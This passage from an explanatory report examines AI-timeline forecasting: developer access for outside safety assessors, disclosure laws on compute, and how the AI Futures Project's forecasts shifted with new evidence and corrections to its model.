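OpenAI has moved more cautiously. It signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz thinks these fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Such cases could make staff reluctant to share information, regardless of how much access the agreements allow.

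Existing laws would add little to public forecasts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a company could comply without publishing a figure for uplift or compute. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, as Chan and colleagues note, but forecasters would benefit only if regulators released the figures.

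Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect sensitive metrics confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. This could work well for timeline forecasts, which often depend more on growth rates than on absolute levels. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had accelerated 1.9-fold influenced many forecasts without revealing how much compute the company uses. Regulators could similarly publish the yearly growth in companies' largest training runs and in their compute for experiments.

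### Whether new results change forecasts

Forecasters sometimes say in advance how they will respond to evidence. Kokotajlo did so in AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, and the two later updates show what happened.

| Kokotajlo's rule in December 2025 | Evidence by August 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Move to earlier dates if the horizon trend continues or speeds up | New systems stayed on the fast trend since 2024 | His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
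| Refit the model, and perhaps rebuild it, once there is a reliable uplift trend | Staff surveys and METR's trials, but no reliable trend | The group added a method based on uplift and gave it the most weight |
| Move earlier or later depending on revenue growth in 2026 | Growth was heading for his higher threshold | The group added a method based on revenue |
| Possibly make a large change if AI gains more, or less, from extra working time than expected | Neither update reports a result | None |

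He largely kept to these rules, and even adopted uplift before the data met his own standard. The rules specify only which direction a result would move his forecast. If he had also written down the date he would forecast after each plausible result, readers could calculate in advance what a study would be worth to him.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If both predictions are right, the choice of tasks and success rate will matter more to a horizon forecast than another year of the trend. Another Redwood Research post gives Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance of coming true and describes the progress that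 would require.

Measurements have not always been the main reason for a change of forecast. In December 2025 AI Futures Project wrote that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new evidence had. On Lifland's median settings, the new model gave a date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, five years later than the old one:

- Two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, and a bug had inflated the uplift it assumed.
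- One year came from including compute for experiments.
- One year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
- One year came from new parameter values, mostly for time horizons. Slower growth than expected in the 80% horizon accounted for 0.6 of that year.

So at least three of the five years came from corrections to the model, and only slightly more than half a year came from the horizon data.

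The April 2026 revision relied much more on data. The group added METR's newer task set and results for three more AI systems, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple calculation separates the effects of the two changes. Starting from an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, the best result when Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, steady doubling would reach three working years in 68 months at the old rate and one working year in 43 months at the new rate. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 25-month difference comes from the doubling time, depending on which change is made first. The rest, still a substantial part, comes from a judgement about the requirement. The actual forecast moved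 by only about a year and a half because the full model includes other effects.

Adding the uplift and revenue methods in August barely changed the group's dates but made the forecasters somewhat more confident. New evidence will probably matter more now than in 2025, because the model can use uplift data directly. The earlier version anchored the requirement only to time horizons, so even an excellent uplift study would have influenced the date less.

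Measurements had affected the inputs before then. METR's first developer trial came out after *AI 2027*, and AI Futures Project acknowledged in a reply that the scenario's estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. The group came to think that uplift had reached that level only in late 2025. But published dates don't always reflect forecasters' current views. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that Kokotajlo's median moved later while they were writing the scenario, and that changing its timeline would have taken a lot of work.

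AI Futures Project said that a year of new evidence should reduce uncertainty on average, but that evidence pointing to later dates could increase it. Compute and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed produces a wider range of dates.
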